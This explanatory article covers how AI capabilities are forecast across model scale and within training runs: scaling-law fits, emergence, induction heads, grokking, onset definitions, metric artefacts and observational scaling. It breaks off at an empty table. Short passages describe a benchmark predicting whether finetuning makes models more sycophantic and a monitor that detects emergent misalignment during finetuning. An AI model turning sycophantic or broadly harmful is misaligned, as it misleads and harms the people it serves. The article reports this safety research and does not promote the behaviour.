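# Forecasting when AI capabilities appear: across model scale and within a training run

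## Model scale, training time and the two forecasting questions

Forecasting AI capabilities means trying to predict what an AI model will be able to do. A capability here is something a model can do, such as adding three-digit numbers or answering multiple-choice questions about law, measured by its score on a stated test. Most of the work concerns large language models, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT. Developers spend very large sums on each new model, and some skills have appeared in larger models with no trace in the smaller ones before them.

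AI capabilities can be forecast across model scale or within a training run. A scale forecast uses smaller or weaker models to predict what a larger one will do. A within-run forecast predicts what a model still in training will be able to do later in the run, or when it will gain a given capability.

### Parameters, steps and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the parameters start as random numbers and that nobody adjusts them by hand. Instead, an algorithm adjusts them during training. The developer first splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the algorithm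 then shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. One such update, on one batch of text, is a training step. The random number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the data is the run's seed. The developer periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, which researchers can later test as if it were a finished model.

For example, the Pythia models, an open family often used for research on training, were each trained for 143,000 steps. Each step covers about two million tokens, so a full run covers roughly 300 billion. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), who used these models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, had 154 checkpoints for each run.

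The usual measure of progress during this stage, called pretraining, is the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.5 nats means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 8%, taking the geometric mean across tokens.

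Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, it is about 6ND, because each token takes two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to calculate the update.

### The loss formula

Loss falls with more parameters and with more data, and it does so regularly enough to fit a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and proposed

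L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

The constant E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

The constants in the 2022 paper were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the curve. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as its authors confirmed, and the paper had also rounded the exponents too coarsely. The corrected fit is

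L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Take a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and then spend four times the compute in two different ways.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| Larger model, more data | 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10^20 | 0.281 | 0.276 | 2.374 |
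| Same model, more steps | 1 billion | 80 billion | 4.8 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.214 | 2.389 |

The losses are close, but they have different causes. Doubling both parameters and training tokens shrinks both penalties. Training for more steps shrinks only the data penalty, so the one-billion-parameter model can never get below 1.817 + 0.357 = 2.174, however long the run. Developers who want the lowest loss for their money therefore increase parameters and tokens together. The refitted formula puts the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the formula that this ratio hardly changes as the budget grows, because the two exponents are nearly equal.

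The formula describes finished runs. Developers make the updates smaller as a run nears its planned end, which lowers the loss further. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the loss partway through a long run overstates the loss that a shorter run, planned to stop at that point, would have reached. A checkpoint at 20 billion tokens from the run in the last row would have a loss somewhat above 2.530. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's errors also grew as the gap in compute widened between the models used to fit it and the model being predicted.

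Predicting a model's loss accurately is also not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Barak (2023) points out in the essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* that one could know a future model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

### Emergence across scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the standard account of that gap in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near chance over a long range of compute, then rises well above chance. Each point on the graph is a separate, finished model.

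One example from Wei and colleagues is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of compute, then the score jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but the jump came at about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters. The onset, meaning the point at which a capability meets some stated criterion, therefore depends on the model family and its training data as much as on the skill. Wei and colleagues also say that it is not a fixed property of the ability.

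Flat performance across model sizes can also mislead forecasts about larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 failed at every size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 training FLOP, without the architectural change they had proposed.

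"Scale" in these comparisons combines several quantities, since a model trained with more compute usually has more parameters as well. But models trained with the same compute can differ in size. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on more than four times as much data. Chinchilla performed better on a wide range of tests.

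This definition is still standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it, along with the objection that some of the apparent jumps come from the choice of metric.

### Emergence within a run

Emergence can be studied over training time as well as across model scale. In the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhilin Zhao (2026) writes A(t) for a model's test ability after t training steps and also treats a sudden rise in A(t) as emergence. Only the amount of training changes along this axis, while the data source, architecture and number of parameters stay the same.

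The best-known case in language models is the induction head. Language models are transformers, whose attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads, however long they train.

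Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In the models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using their context. Their loss had been less than 0.15 nats lower on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, and this gap grew to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already occurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

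The other standard case is grokking, which is late and sudden generalisation after memorisation. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the entries in a table of division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy on the training half was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half improved very little until 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near a million. Anyone who had stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

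Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from what they call abrupt learning, a sudden drop in the training loss itself. In grokking, only performance on new examples jumps, after the training loss has already settled. Induction heads are an example of abrupt learning. It is less clear whether grokking happens when large language models are trained. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found smaller delayed jumps, staggered across different groups of training data, rather than a single moment at which a model passes from memorising to generalising.

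### Why "when" is usually harder than "whether"

A forecaster may ask whether a model four times larger than the current one will have a given capability, or at which step of a training run the capability will appear.

Both can be expressed in terms of compute. Across finished models, a fourfold increase in compute usually means more parameters and more data, as in the second row of the table. Within a run, it means only more steps. At two million tokens per step, the model in the last row goes from step 10,000 to step 40,000 with the same billion parameters. A curve of score against compute from a family of finished models therefore cannot simply be used to predict when one of them will reach a given score during training, even though pretraining loss gives the two axes a common measure.

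Evidence is also scarcer for the question about timing. Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train a large model only once. Forecasters can use a series of smaller, finished models to predict across scale, but within a run they have only the unfinished curve and any onset times the developer recorded in smaller runs, where the same skill may well have appeared at a different point.

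The loss curve is little help because it averages over so many tokens. Suppose that a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and improves the prediction of those tokens by 2 nats. Learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.00002 nats, too little to notice. The induction-head transition leaves a visible bump, but Olsson and colleagues regard that as a sign of how widespread the change is, and expect the effect of learning something like arithmetic to be microscopic on the same curve. Zhilin Zhao describes a simple model in which a network acquires many separate skills, each suddenly and the commonly useful ones first. The many small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve because the skills' frequencies of use follow a heavy-tailed distribution.

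Chance also affects when a skill appears. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, to find the checkpoint at which each model first completed a repeated string correctly. Models of the same size first did so at widely different steps. Some of the smaller models never did, while all ten succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models succeeded earlier on average. When the skill appeared, the probability of the correct answer jumped between consecutive checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart for most of the run. These are elementary skills in very small models, and the study leaves open whether harder skills follow the same pattern. *PolyPythias* (2025), which also compared ten seeds at five sizes, found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. The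 two results are compatible if differences between seeds average out over a broad set of measurements but still affect when a particular skill appears.

Random variation between training runs also affects forecasts across scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset part of it at random 80 times, and retrained each copy on a mixture containing 10% exam questions. The copies split into two groups, one scoring near zero on the exam and the other at or above chance, with few in between. When they used a model three times larger, every copy landed in the higher-scoring group. A forecast of whether a model of a given size will acquire a skill should therefore also be a probability. Forecasting timing adds a second unknown, the training step at which the skill appears.

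That step can change a lot with the training settings. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time a minimal transformer takes to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. Regular relationships like this would make within-run forecasts possible, but they also mean that an onset time from one set-up is little use for predicting onset in another until someone has worked out how to correct for the differences.

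Forecasting within a training run is usually harder than forecasting across model scale, but not always. A within-run forecaster can examine the model itself at every checkpoint, which is impossible when forecasting the capabilities of a larger model that does not exist yet.

Safety evaluators need to forecast which capabilities will appear at a given model scale before a run begins, while there is time to build tests and safeguards for a dangerous capability or to reconsider the run. During the run, they need to forecast when a capability will appear, because thorough tests are too slow to repeat at every checkpoint and a skill can go from absent to present between two checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues raised the concern that harmful behaviour could in principle appear just as abruptly.

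## Stating a forecast so that it can be scored

People can't score a forecast like "this model will soon be good at law", because they can argue afterwards about what "soon" and "good" meant. A more precise version would be: "There is a 70% chance that, before step 10,000, the model will answer at least half of these 500 four-option law questions correctly at two checkpoints in a row, with five worked examples in the prompt."

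A forecast about few-shot scores, which come from tests with a few worked examples in the prompt, does not apply to finetuned models, because finetuning (further training on examples of the task) can bring out the same capability in weaker models. The number of questions limits how precisely a test measures accuracy. On 500 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% will often score two percentage points higher or lower by luck.

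### Whether, when and how well

The usual way to score a forecast of whether a capability will appear is the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the capability appears and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains over 5,000 questions in this form, about misbehaviour rather than capabilities. Each asks whether finetuning a certain model on a certain dataset will make it, for example, more sycophantic. The answer is "yes" only if the increase is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless finetuning causes in that model. About 22% of the test questions resolve to "yes", so forecasting 22% every time would get a Brier score of 0.172. The paper's best forecaster scored 0.134, which is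 a much smaller improvement over 0.172 than over 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

They also measured how well each forecaster ranked the cases, using the AUROC, which is the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher probability than a random "no" case. Their best forecaster scored 0.801. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four input signals, ranked the cases nearly as well, scoring 0.785, but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score was 0.206, worse than saying 22% every time.

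A forecast of when a capability will appear needs a date, a margin of error and a probability that it never appears. A forecast of how well a model will perform needs a score at a stated point. This score is best forecast separately from whether the capability appears, because training runs can split into successes and failures, even under continuous metrics. For example, if 30% of runs will score 80% and the rest zero, the average is 24%, which no run will score. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. As the models grew, the most common result jumped suddenly, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually.

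### Three definitions of onset

Take a run that the developer tests every 1,000 steps on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 25% | 27% | 33% | 45% | 56% | 60% |

With a fixed criterion of 50%, onset is at step 6,000, the first checkpoint to reach it. If the criterion is half the run's maximum score, the threshold is 30% and onset is at step 4,000. The bend, where the flat part of the curve meets the rising part, is at about step 3,300. A straight line fitted to the scores of 33, 45 and 56% climbs 11.5 points per 1,000 steps and meets the 25% floor there.

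All three are reasonable, but they describe different events. The bend is where improvement starts, while the 50% criterion is a level that someone considered useful. A forecast of "step 4,000" could be exactly right or 2,000 steps early, depending on which event is used to score it.

A fixed score has the advantage that everyone can agree on it before the run starts, but the choice of score greatly affects when the onset is recorded. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) uses five thresholds, from 30% to 70%, and leaves the onset undefined if a run never reaches the threshold. In its example, the four lower thresholds put the onset at steps 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000, and the 70% threshold gives no onset.

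Half the maximum is a worse choice, because the maximum can change after onset. If the run continues and one odd checkpoint at step 20,000 scores 70%, the threshold rises to 35% and onset moves from step 4,000 to step 5,000, though the early checkpoints haven't changed. An outlier of 92% would move onset to step 6,000. The fixed criterion stays where it was. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, switched to fixed criteria after a late outlier broke a half-maximum rule. A half-maximum rule also ignores guessing. In a run that peaked at 48%, the threshold would be 24%, and a model that had learned nothing would pass it.

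A single checkpoint can still meet a fixed criterion early by chance, so Howe required small language models to meet it at two evaluations in a row.

The bend doesn't depend on an arbitrary pass mark, but it does depend on the fit. Adding the 27% checkpoint to the line above moves the bend to about step 2,960. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted three joined line segments, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and took the first joint as the onset. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used two segments and plotted the score against pretraining loss:

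score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the floor, A is the slope and E is the loss at which improvement starts. While L is above E, the score stays at B. Both fits need data from after the rise, so they are better for scoring a forecast afterwards than for detecting an onset as it happens.

### Jumps that come from the marking

A test's scoring method can also make an ability appear suddenly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that this explained many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues and others had reported. If an answer is n tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^n.

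| Chance of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens out of 5 | Whole 5-token answer right | Whole 20-token answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p, the chance of getting each token right, rises, but the score on 20-token answers stays close to zero until p is above 80%, then rises sharply. Small test sets make the change look even more sudden. A model with p = 30% gets 0.24% of five-token answers right, so on 100 questions it will most likely score zero and appear to have no ability.

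Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer), performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

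"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed there appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the correct option gets the highest probability and zero otherwise. The paper also produced sudden jumps on purpose by changing the metric. Transformers that got steadily better at classifying single handwritten characters seemed to improve suddenly when the score counted only sets of characters with no mistakes.

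The automatic search for jumps in this survey of BIG-Bench is less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula that divides the total change in score by a typical step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (2025) points out that four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90% would fall below the threshold, although most people would call that a jump. The 92% figure doesn't depend on the formula, because it comes from abilities that a researcher had labelled by hand.

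The choice of metric can also change when a capability appears within a training run. Aoyama and colleagues tested whether models could complete a repeated pair of tokens. Accuracy improved slightly later than the average rank of the correct token did, because accuracy doesn't change when the correct token moves from 50,257th place to second.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some of the reported emergent abilities of language models came from the analysis, not that such abilities never occur. Others have since found jumps that remain when the metric is changed. Wei and colleagues had already shown jumps in performance on three BIG-Bench tasks under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words. Their evidence is fairly weak, because Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations show that BLEU and one version of ROUGE also change sharply.

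Multiple-choice exams provide better evidence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score for checkpoints on MMLU, a broad exam in English, and C-Eval, a Chinese one. All three metrics started to improve once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues also saw emergence with a probability-based metric on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. So a smoother metric can remove the jump caused by the scoring and still leave a point before which performance doesn't seem to improve.

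The other reply is that the all-or-nothing outcome is often the one that matters. CSET notes that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't do it at all. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak compares this to an athlete who jumps gradually higher but suddenly starts clearing a one-metre hurdle. Many real tasks need a long series of steps to go right, and until a model has solved such a task, forecasters may not know how to break it into predictable parts. CSET adds that researchers found the smooth metrics only after they knew about the jumps.

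Where a smooth metric exists, it makes sense to forecast that metric and then convert the forecast into a task success rate, but the conversion magnifies errors. For a task with 100 steps, a forecast of 99% reliability per step implies a 37% success rate. If the true reliability is 98%, the success rate is 13%. These figures come from raising the per-step reliability to the 100th power, which is an approximation because the steps aren't really independent.

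### Units and intervals

Forecasters can state a capability's onset in training steps, tokens, compute or loss, and the choice can reverse a conclusion about which run reached it first. When Aoyama and colleagues used larger batches, so that the model saw more text at each step, induction heads formed after fewer steps but more tokens. A forecast that a capability will appear earlier in one run than in another can therefore be scored only if it names the unit.

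Loss lets forecasters compare models of different sizes, but only if they measure it on the same text. To compare two model families trained on different data, Snell and colleagues had to measure the loss of both on a shared third dataset. Forecasters also have to convert loss into compute or training steps before anyone can plan around it. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true onset. For the one-billion-parameter model in the previous section, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats takes about 2.3 times the compute if parameters and tokens grow together, so the margin is wider than it looks. Many of their predictions had much smaller errors.

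An interval is more informative than a single number. If a forecaster gives many 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the onset. The width also matters, since an interval from step 1 to step 1,000,000 would nearly always contain the onset but be useless.

### Baselines and false alarms

A forecast should beat the best guess that requires no skill. For onset times, that guess is usually the typical onset in earlier runs with the same settings, which can be hard to beat. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed, and all of them learned to copy repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Guessing step 6,525 for every run would have been off by at most 875 steps.

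An alarm is false if it goes off in a negative run, one in which the capability never appears. But some negative runs stopped before the capability had time to appear. If the example run had ended at step 5,000, it would have counted as negative under the 50% criterion, and an alarm at step 4,000 would have counted as false even though the capability would have appeared with more training. Howe separates such runs from those where the model has learned the wrong structure and those built so that the capability can't form, for instance by removing the data it depends on.

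Howe chose alarm thresholds that kept the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, and required at least five negative runs in each part of the data. But if there are only five and none sets off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same confidence level would take 59 negative runs without an alarm.

### Lead time

The lead factor is the compute or steps at onset divided by the compute or steps when the forecast could be made. If an alarm goes off at step 3,000 in the example run and onset is at step 6,000, the lead factor is 2. If onset is instead defined as reaching half the maximum, the lead factor is 1.33, and if it is defined as the bend, the lead factor is 1.1. Forecasters who define onset afterwards can make their warning look much longer than it was.

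For forecasts across scale, the lead factor is the compute of the first model past onset divided by the most compute used for any model in the forecast. Snell and colleagues achieved a lead factor of 4.3 on MMLU but only 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. Within a run that proceeds at a steady pace, the lead factor converts easily into time, so after 30 days of training, a factor of 1.2 gives six days' notice. A ratio may also carry over to new settings better than a number of steps. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the number of steps between alarm and onset more than doubled, but onset still came at about 1.19 times the alarm step.

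Studies often report only how well a signal ranks the runs from earliest onset to latest. This can be misleading, because a signal that goes off during the jump will rank them almost perfectly but give no warning. Across the 30 transformers, Howe compared a signal from inside the model with a threshold on training loss that was chosen with hindsight to perform as well as possible. Both had a rank correlation of 0.977 with onset, where 1 is a perfect match. The internal signal came a median of 975 steps before onset, and the loss threshold a median of only 50, less than 1% of the time to onset.

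High accuracy at telling bad checkpoints from good ones also doesn't show that a monitor gives advance warning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads a model's internal activity to detect when narrow finetuning has made it broadly harmful. Its AUROC was 0.989. In the 24 runs that turned harmful, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the danger threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero steps. They therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints to test, rather than as an advance warning.

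Lead time is just as misleading when reported without accuracy. An alarm that always goes off at step 1 has the longest possible lead time, but it is false in every negative run. Forecasters should therefore report accuracy, lead time and the false-alarm rate together. Under Howe's rules, an alarm after onset gets no lead time, and a run that reaches onset without an alarm counts as a miss.

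## Predicting a larger model from the benchmark scores of existing models

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models just to fit a scaling curve, but they can test the many models that developers have already released. These models come from different families, which differ in training data and design, so the same amount of compute produces a much better model in one family than in another. A single curve of score against compute therefore fits them poorly.

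In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) replaced compute with a measure of ability calculated from ordinary benchmark scores. Their method, observational scaling, assumes that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences between models, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

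### From benchmark scores to a forecast

Ruan and colleagues started with 77 base models, which have only been pretrained, from 21 families such as Meta's Llama-2, which comes in three sizes. They collected each model's scores on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-C (school science), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), GSM8K (maths word problems), HumanEval (programming), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and XWinograd (working out what a pronoun refers to, in several languages).

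They then ran a principal component analysis on the table of scores, which finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first, a general component that is roughly an average of all eight tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a reasoning component, which emphasises maths and code, and a programming component brought the total to about 97%. A model's values on these three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃, therefore summarise its eight scores fairly well.

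Within a family f, each component rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

For the general component, the line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family. The slope θ_f and the intercept ν_f differ between families, and together they describe how efficiently each family uses compute.

The next step relates the components to accuracy Y on the target task, using an S-shaped curve with the same weights for every family:

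x = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Y = σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Accuracy is close to zero when x is very negative, 50% when x is zero, and close to 100% when x is large. Ruan and colleagues also allowed for a floor of up to 20%, but the best-fitting floor was usually zero.

Finally, they converted x into compute, using Llama-2 as the reference family. Within one family, the two equations combine into x = w log C + b. Solving for C gives log C = (x − b)/w, where C is the compute that a member of that family would have needed to match the model.

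### A worked example

One of the tasks was two-digit multiplication. Ruan and colleagues left out GSM8K here, because a maths test would have made the forecast too easy. Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so x can be calculated directly from the scores by multiplying out its formula. The table applies the paper's published weights to the scores of BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 7B, with 7 billion.

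| | Weight | BLOOM score | Weight × score | Gemma 7B score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.62 | 0.309 | 0.50 | 0.660 | 1.07 |
| ARC-C | 1.95 | 0.504 | 0.98 | 0.611 | 1.19 |
| HellaSwag | 0.55 | 0.764 | 0.42 | 0.825 | 0.45 |
| Winogrande | −0.63 | 0.721 | −0.45 | 0.785 | −0.49 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.14 | 0.398 | 0.06 | 0.449 | 0.06 |
| XWinograd | 6.80 | 0.736 | 5.00 | 0.784 | 5.33 |
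| HumanEval | 6.52 | 0.122 | 0.80 | 0.335 | 2.19 |
| Constant | | | −8.00 | | −8.00 |
| x (from unrounded figures) | | | −0.70 | | 1.80 |
| Predicted accuracy | | | 33% | | 86% |

BLOOM used more compute than the other model (3.9 × 10^23 FLOP versus 2.5 × 10^23), so a curve based on compute alone would have predicted a higher score for BLOOM.

For Llama-2 models on the same task, x = 2.22 log₁₀(C/10^21) − 4.45. Setting x to BLOOM's −0.70 gives C = 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP, so a Llama-2 model could match BLOOM with about an eighth of the compute BLOOM used. Gemma 7B is equivalent to a Llama-2 model trained with 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 2.6 times the compute Google used to train Gemma.

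For a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, x is 1.05 and the Llama-2 formula predicts 74% accuracy. Predicted accuracy reaches 50% at 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and raising it from 10% to 90% takes about 95 times as much compute. For three-digit subtraction, the same rise takes only about six times as much, which would look like a sudden jump in a model family with three or four sizes. Ruan and colleagues think this is why people have mistaken some smooth but steep curves for discontinuities.

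The weights don't explain why a model can do arithmetic. In the subtraction formula, XWinograd has a weight of 34, even though it tests the understanding of pronouns. Because the weight is so large, an error of three percentage points in the XWinograd score would move a forecast from 50% to 74%.

### How well the forecasts did

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used for the smallest Llama-2 model, and predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, which were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Many of the 47 models were already close to perfect on the arithmetic tasks, so for those tasks Ruan and colleagues lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute.

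The curves predicted the rise from near chance to high accuracy on all four tasks, with much smaller errors than curves based on compute. They did less well on transcribing words into phonetic symbols, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that none of their benchmarks covered that skill well. When they moved the cutoff between the models used to fit the curves and the models being predicted, curves based on the three components still had a lower total error than curves based on compute in seven of eight set-ups.

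They also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to take a series of actions. For these predictions they used chat models, including some whose developers don't disclose training compute. They held out the top 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The forecasts were close, even though the models used in the fit scored much lower. But one or two models is a very small test, and when they held out the top 20% on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

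The method can also forecast how much a prompting technique will help. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model examples with the reasoning written out, so that it writes out its own reasoning. According to the fitted formulas, a Llama-2 model trained with 10^22 FLOP would score 2.5% on GSM8K without this technique and 3% with it. At 10^24 FLOP, it would score 18% without the technique and 64% with it. Someone who tried the technique only on small models could conclude that it was useless.

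A forecaster can tune a method until it fits the held-out data. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, the most capable open model at the time. The formulas remained accurate on the four emergent tasks. The forecast for GSM8K without chain-of-thought was somewhat inaccurate, but still better than one based on compute.

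### What the forecaster must already know

Some of the fitted models have to score at least slightly above chance on the target task, because otherwise there is no rise in scores to fit. The confidence intervals were wider on Persian questions, where very few models scored above chance. Ruan and colleagues had to leave IFEval and MuSR out of a newer set of benchmarks because no open model in their collection did well enough on them. Tasks on which every available model scores at chance need a different forecasting method.

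The forecaster also needs the future model's benchmark scores. In all of these tests, Ruan and colleagues predicted the stronger models' scores on the target task from their actual scores on the standard benchmarks. This is useful for someone who has a new model and wants to predict its score on an expensive test. But before the model exists, the forecaster has to estimate its benchmark scores from smaller models in its family, or assume that the family is as efficient as a known one. Errors in that estimate add to the errors in the curve.

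This makes the advance notice shorter than it looks. The fitted curve predicts that a Llama-2 model would reach 50% on unscrambling words at about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, over 13 times the compute of any model in the fit. But placing that point on the Llama-2 scale requires benchmark scores from at least one of the two larger Llama-2 models, because only the smallest was in the fit. Some fitted models were also much stronger than their compute would suggest. For example, Microsoft's Phi-2 matches a Llama-2 model with almost 12 times its compute, by the multiplication formula.

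Estimating from a single model family is difficult because most families have few models. Ruan and colleagues found that predicting task performance directly from compute within one family usually took at least five models. They tried this with two families, Qwen1.5 and OPT, and the forecasts from each were accurate on one task and poor on another.

All 77 models were finished, so the curves can't date an onset within a training run.

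### Forecasting agents by date

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish their training compute, so *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tried using release dates instead. It forecasts the scores of the best model available at a given time. It compares six methods, which predict the benchmark score from either the release date or the training compute. They do this directly, through the general component, or through the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

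They tested the methods on 38 existing models by fitting each method to earlier releases and predicting later ones. Going from date to general component to benchmark was the most accurate, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Going through Elo gave 9.5, and predicting directly from the date gave 12.5. They chose Elo for the real forecasts because nearly every leading model has a public rating. The method has two steps:

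Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

The tests were short, with some covering only two months of releases, while the forecasts looked almost a year ahead.

Their main target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and other issues from Python projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. The score depends partly on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions, and more generally on elicitation, the effort people put into getting the best out of a model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For early 2026, they forecast 54% or 55% with low elicitation and 85% or 87% with high elicitation, as the figures differ slightly between parts of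 the paper.

| | Forecast in February 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
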